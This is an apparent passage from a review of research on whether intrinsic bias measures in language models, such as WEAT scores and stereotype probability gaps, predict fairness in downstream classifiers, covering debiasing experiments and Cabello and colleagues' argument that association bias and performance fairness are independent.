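Tokpo and colleagues object that Steed and colleagues tested one of their debiasing methods with a probability-based score that doesn't properly capture the part of the model the method acts on. A large drop in the score might then be weak evidence about the representations. This criticism of the experiment is fair, but it doesn't affect the comparison with random weights.

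In the toxicity task, the pretrained model's associations do carry over to the classifier for words missing from the fine-tuning data. Steed and colleagues removed from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned one of the identity terms. The classifier built on the pretrained RoBERTa kept nearly the same biases (a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones), and their model rated the single word "gay" as toxic. With random weights, the correlation fell to 0.09.

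This might also explain the contrast in Katô and Miyao's results. Few of the documents used to train a coreference system are likely to mention a hairdresser, so the system has to rely on the word's vector. The hate speech classifier learned from tens of thousands of labelled tweets, and annotators had labelled African-American English as abusive more often. It could learn this link from the labels, whatever the embedding contained. Keeping the vectors fixed doesn't prevent that, because the classifier can still learn how to treat each vector. If this explanation is right, the correlation between WEAT and the WinoBias gap should be weaker for occupations that are common in the training documents, but nobody seems to have checked this.

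Changing the task data doesn't always help either. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the new biases had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. But Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov cut the bias from 0.76 to 0.32 by dropping biographies. One possible reason for the difference is that Steed and colleagues had already removed the pronouns from the biographies. With pronouns present, a classifier can learn that "she" makes "nurse" more likely, and balancing the data removes that shortcut. The two studies also measured bias differently, and the biases in Steed and colleagues' experiment could all have shrunk while still having a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones.

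### Debiasing larger models before they make decisions

More recent evidence suggests that reducing bias inside a language model can make decisions a little fairer. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* studies three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Its intrinsic metric compares the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men" to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" The debiasing method lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer, raises that of the other, and penalizes any difference between them. It also keeps the model's answers to neutral prompts close to the original ones.

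Without the penalty on differences, the probability Gemma 2 assigned to the stereotypical answers fell from 0.81 to nearly zero, which replaced one bias with its opposite.

After debiasing, the experimenters fine-tuned the models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk from short descriptions. These tasks cover the same topic and groups as the intrinsic metric, but don't use exactly the same words. The table compares the intrinsic gap with the difference between the shares of men and women for whom the model predicts a high income.

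| Model | Intrinsic gap | Gap in predicted high incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 |

The intrinsic gap shrank by 85 to 93 percent, but the gap in predictions shrank by only 2 to 3 percent. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the income data, since logistic regression without a language model had a gap of 0.326 on the same task.

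Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons across the three tasks and three fairness measures. The improvement was statistically significant for two of the measures (p = 0.019 for each) but not for the gap in accuracy (p = 0.089). The tests were one-sided, checking only for improvement, and treated nine comparisons on the same three datasets as independent, so the p-values overstate the evidence somewhat. In one of the clear failures, Llama's intrinsic gap nearly vanished, but the difference between men and women in its credit predictions more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118. The paper therefore doesn't claim that a larger drop in intrinsic bias leads to a larger gain in fairness.

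By contrast, Sivakumar and colleagues found strong agreement between intrinsic and extrinsic bias when they prompted their models without fine-tuning them, so no task data could override what the models had already learned.

### Are association and performance separate properties?

All these explanations assume that the two metrics ought to agree unless something interferes. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, reject that assumption. Their argument has four premises:

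1. Association bias concerns how a model represents words that refer to a group, such as "woman".
2. Fairness, in the sense of equal performance, concerns how well the model works for members of the group when they use it.
3. Changing how the model represents a group's words can improve its performance for that group only if members use those words more often than other people do, or use them differently.
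4. Members often don't.

If the premises are right, we have no general reason to expect the two to correlate. Cabello and colleagues call the condition in the third premise the In-Group Affinity Assumption.

They illustrate the argument with an imaginary country whose people come from the north, east, west or south. Nobody uses the word for their own region, and each of the four words serves as an insult in one other region. Southerners, for instance, use "northern" to express negative sentiment. A program that classifies sentiment learns that "northern" is negative, which looks like a bias against northerners. But removing this association doesn't help the program understand northerners, who never use the word. It makes the program worse at understanding southerners. (The harm depends on what the program does with a word it knows nothing about. Half of the words people use in this country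 are negative, so a program that falls back on the most common sentiment would still guess correctly.)

A performance gap can also arise without any biased association. Cabello and colleagues give the example of people with dyslexia, whose spelling varies more. A model may perform worse on their writing even if it has learned no biased association with dyslexia and its training data represent them fairly.

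Cabello and colleagues support the fourth premise with studies in which people talked a lot about groups other than their own. On Chinese social media, some of the words most typical of young women were the names of male pop stars. Democrats on Twitter mentioned Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans did. The researchers recognize slurs as an exception, since members of a group may use a reclaimed slur without hostility, but they consider slurs too rare to matter in most applications.

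They also compared 13 language models. Three intrinsic metrics measured associations between "he" or "she" and 60 occupations. To measure fairness, they gave the models sentences with a missing word, such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ...", and checked whether the models' guesses agreed more with men's answers or with women's. They concluded that bias and fairness were uncorrelated, but reported only the sign of each correlation.

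In the scores published for each model, five of the six correlations between the size of the bias score and the fairness gap lie between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth, between one version of WEAT and one measure of the gap, is 0.61, meaning that more biased models had larger gaps. With 13 models, a correlation above about 0.55 is significant, although one significant result among six could be luck. Even a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value as high as 0.55, so the experiment gives little support for a link but can't show that the metrics are unrelated. The metrics also weren't matched, since a sentence about Cal has nothing to do with occupations.

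The best reply to Cabello and colleagues' argument is that it concerns the people who write a text, while many extrinsic metrics concern the people a text describes. A system that always treats physicians as men fails female physicians, whoever wrote the sentence. Cabello and colleagues make this distinction themselves when they say that performance on WinoBias isn't fairness in their sense, which would require comparing sentences written by women with sentences written by men. Their argument therefore gives no reason to doubt the strong correlation that Katô and Miyao found on WinoBias.

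The argument does apply to the racial gap in hate speech detection, which concerns the people who wrote the tweets. But the extraction method meets the In-Group Affinity Assumption by design, since it selects words such as "tryna" and "goin" because they are more common in African-American-sounding tweets than in others. The thought experiment depends on words that a group never uses about itself, so it doesn't describe this case.

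The correlations for race were still weak. Words typical of a group may be necessary for a WEAT score to predict how well a classifier works for that group's members, but they aren't sufficient.
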